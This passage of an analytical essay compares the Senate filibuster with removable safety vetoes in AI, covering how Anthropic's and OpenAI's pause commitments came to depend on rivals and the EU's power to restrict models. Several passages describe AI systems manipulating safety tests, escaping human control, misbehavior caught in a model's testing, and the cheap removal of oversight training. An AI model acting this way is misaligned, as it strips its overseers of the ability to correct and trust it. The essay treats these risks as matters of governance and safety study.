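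Law supports the last of these vetoes, so a company can't revoke a decision to restrict its model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

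### Pledges that came to depend on rivals

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Scaling means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

In a footnote to that version, Anthropic said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments.

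By May 2025 both companies had written more ordinary competition into their policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced in April that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

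Anthropic's version 2.2, which took effect that May, still required the company to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place. But a footnote now said that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

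In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version in effect since July (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Policy | When the company promised to hold back | How rivals' conduct could change that |
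|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Whenever its safety measures fell behind its models | Only in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Until safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm | It might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Until the required safeguards were in place | It might lower them if a rival passed a threshold without equivalents |
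| Anthropic, July 2026 | When it is clearly ahead, or when every leading rival has strong safety measures | The promise to delay applies only in those two situations |

The two situations in the last row concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic's test is roughly whether AI could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or is helping to double the pace of AI progress. Once a model meets that test, whether Anthropic must delay depends on what its competitors have.

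If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make that argument, it must delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions. A third clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safety measure at comparable cost, but not necessarily to delay.

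That leaves out the case in which a careless rival is close behind, which is when the 2023 promise would have disadvantaged Anthropic most. The 2026 policy contains no promise to delay in that case, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the clauses don't cover. In April 2026 it added language clarifying that it remains free to pause.

The clause about careful competitors resembles tit-for-tat without the cooperative first move. If two companies adopt it, each has to delay only when it has strong evidence of the other's precautions, so neither has to go first. Anthropic answers that companies can give each other that evidence by investing in demonstrating their precautions, as it intends to do.

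Anthropic (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, gives three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, which made it harder to persuade others to act.
- **An anti-regulatory political climate.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would join in as the dangers became clearer. Federal policy had instead moved toward competitiveness and growth.
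- **Requirements too hard to meet alone.** It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest of its security standards for AI models was "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

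In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It also states that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise because of what it expected rivals to do, much as a party in the deterrence model may abolish a veto it would prefer to keep. The resemblance is only partial, because Anthropic also thought that no single company could meet some of the old requirements.

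Critics were unconvinced by clauses of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's sentence about rivals, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

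Anthropic had made smaller changes first. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, explaining that the threats depended little on theft by the few employees capable of it. These changes partly resemble the gradual reinterpretation of norms that Chafetz and Pozen describe, but Anthropic published each one in a dated log, which nobody did as the filibuster became routine.

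### Who could remove each veto, and what would follow

The Senate's history suggests four questions about any veto that rests on restraint: who can remove it, whether the remover expects to need it later, whether anyone would notice a breach, and who could retaliate. The answers in the table are inferences, except where the companies' documents settle them.

| Veto | Who can remove it | Does the remover expect to need it later? | Would anyone notice a breach? | Who can retaliate? |
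|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's choice not to release a model | Its leaders | Yes, if they fear the cost of a harmful release | Perhaps not until the model did harm | Customers, staff and lawmakers |
| A pause provision in a company's policy | Its leaders or board | Partly, if it helps persuade rivals to hold back | A change of text, yes; a lenient judgment, often not | Rivals, by loosening their own policies |
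| The White House accord | Any company that signed it | Yes, if it prevents stricter rules | If auditors' findings become public | The government, by making the terms binding |
| A model's disposition to accept oversight | The developer, or anyone who obtains and retrains the model | The developer does; a thief may not | Not reliably | People, by retraining or shutting down the system, if they still can |
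| The European Commission's power over models | EU lawmakers | Yes, since they will want authority over later models | Usually, since a restricted model would have to stay off the market | The Commission, by fining the company |

Removing a company's veto takes fewer people than removing the Senate's. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. At OpenAI, as of the 2025 framework, internal safety leaders make recommendations and the company's leadership decides. In the Senate, about 50 members must be willing to vote publicly for removing the veto, and a handful of holdouts can stop them.

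A company can also restore its restraint more easily than the Senate can, because it doesn't need a rival's vote. But if it has already released a dangerous model, a new rule won't undo the harm.

Although outsiders can see that a policy's text has changed, they can't easily tell whether the company applied the old text honestly, because that depends on tests it runs itself. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its policy updates page that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It called the risk minimal, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports, with outside review in certain circumstances, and shares unredacted versions with at least 200 employees. These measures make it riskier for the company to breach its policy quietly, but they depend on that same policy, which its board can amend.

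Breaches by a model may be harder to detect. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to recognize and manipulate tests, and that they may one day do much of the research behind the company's safety assessments. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra describe misbehavior that testers caught, so we can't tell from them how much the testers missed.

### Where the Senate comparison fails

The biggest difference is that Senate parties alternate in power. A majority that abolishes the filibuster can expect to be in the minority again, and the minority keeps its seats, its votes and its chance to win the next election. People who lose influence to AI may not get it back, because when they lose the veto they could also lose the means of recovering that influence. In the deterrence model, a party that is certain to stay in power has no reason to keep the veto. An AI system that had escaped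 human control would not face elections, so it would also lack that reason to keep a human veto.

Rivalry between companies is closer to the Senate's, because companies compete repeatedly, watch one another and would all suffer from a catastrophe. But a senator has to guess what only one other party will do, while a company has several rivals. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had a 90 percent chance of keeping its promises, independently of the others, the chance that all five of a company's rivals would keep theirs would be only 59 percent.

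Retaliation also works differently between AI companies than in the Senate. When a new Senate majority uses a precedent its rivals set, much of the harm falls on those rivals. If a company responds to a competitor's weaker safeguards by weakening its own, it may remove the competitor's advantage, but it adds to the danger for everyone. This makes it a poor punishment. Customers or governments could target the offender more precisely.

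A contest between people and AI systems would lack nearly all the features that let Senate parties bargain. It isn't clear that the systems would act as one side, or that they would value the future the way the model assumes. But people have one large advantage that senators lack, since they build and train the systems they would face.

A trained disposition differs from a bargain. The Gang of Fourteen held together because each side gave something up and could withdraw it. Claude's developers train it to prioritize oversight without offering a concession in return. If the training works, the model should accept correction even when it faces no retaliation, like a retiring senator who still declines to filibuster out of habit or belief. Fear of retaliation doesn't assure restraint once one side becomes much stronger.

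If training fails to make an AI respect human vetoes, there may be no shared interest that would lead it to respect them anyway. An AI can also lose this disposition without anyone in charge deciding to remove it. In 2023 Anthropic judged that anyone with a copy of a model could almost certainly undo such training for less than 1 percent of the cost of training the model. Its current plans therefore include protecting models from theft, monitoring its own AI development and testing for hidden goals, none of which depends on the model's goodwill.

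### Whether influence depends on being needed

Humans could lose influence even if no AI system resists a command. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if people keep their formal rights. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, as when wealth from automated businesses buys political influence.

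On this argument, a human veto could become weak without anyone abolishing it. A board might keep its right to stop a release but rely on AI systems for every assessment of the danger, and face ruin if it paused while competitors didn't. Applying the argument to vetoes is an inference.

Critics can answer that even if people were no longer needed, they could still have influence by owning the companies and electing the governments. AI systems that faithfully served them could also warn them about a loss of control and help them resist it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Even if each system did what its user wanted, competition could still push companies and states toward arrangements that few people would choose.

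Many retired people no longer work, yet they vote, own property and receive pensions that politicians hesitate to cut, which counts against a simple version of the argument. But workers have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, just as a Senate majority expects to be a minority someday. AI systems have no comparable prospect of becoming human. The example of retired people is therefore more reassuring about a future in which people remain in charge of the institutions than about one in which they don't.

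### Removable vetoes that last, and laws that replace them

The legislative filibuster has lasted even though a Senate majority could remove it, which is good evidence that a removable veto need not disappear soon. Senators may have kept it partly because they fear the next majority. Belief in the norm, a few stubborn members and the wish for political cover may also have helped, and these reasons don't depend on parties alternating in power.

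They could also operate inside an AI company. Employees or directors may refuse to go along with a release they think is dangerous. An executive who wants to delay a model may find it easier to justify the delay to investors if a written policy requires it. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during intense competition. Still, companies have shown restraint for only a few years, much less time than the filibuster has lasted, and even in the Senate the veto over nominees did not survive.

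The other answer is to replace restraint with law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The two-term limit for presidents passed from convention into law in the same way.

Not all of the voluntary promises have become law. According to Anthropic, these laws require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but a company that does so may still have considerable freedom over when it promises to pause. In May 2026, *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) set out how the company's practices align with the California and EU requirements. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document, which the governance framework describes as sometimes going beyond current law. OpenAI can still change the parts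 that the law does not require.

The Commission's power to restrict a model is much closer to a real veto, and a company's board can't vote it away. That protection would also keep a mistaken rule in place for longer, just as a mistaken constitutional rule would outlast a mistaken Senate norm. The power is also limited, because keeping a model off the European market doesn't by itself stop a company from training it, using it internally or selling it elsewhere.

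The companies say they want wider rules. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which leading developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, and that countries should harmonize their standards. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Both positions are consistent with a company being willing to accept a limit if its rivals had to accept it too, although supporting a future law is easier than obeying an existing one.

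Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to turn its accord into binding regulation. If that requires an ordinary act of Congress, a Senate minority can filibuster it.
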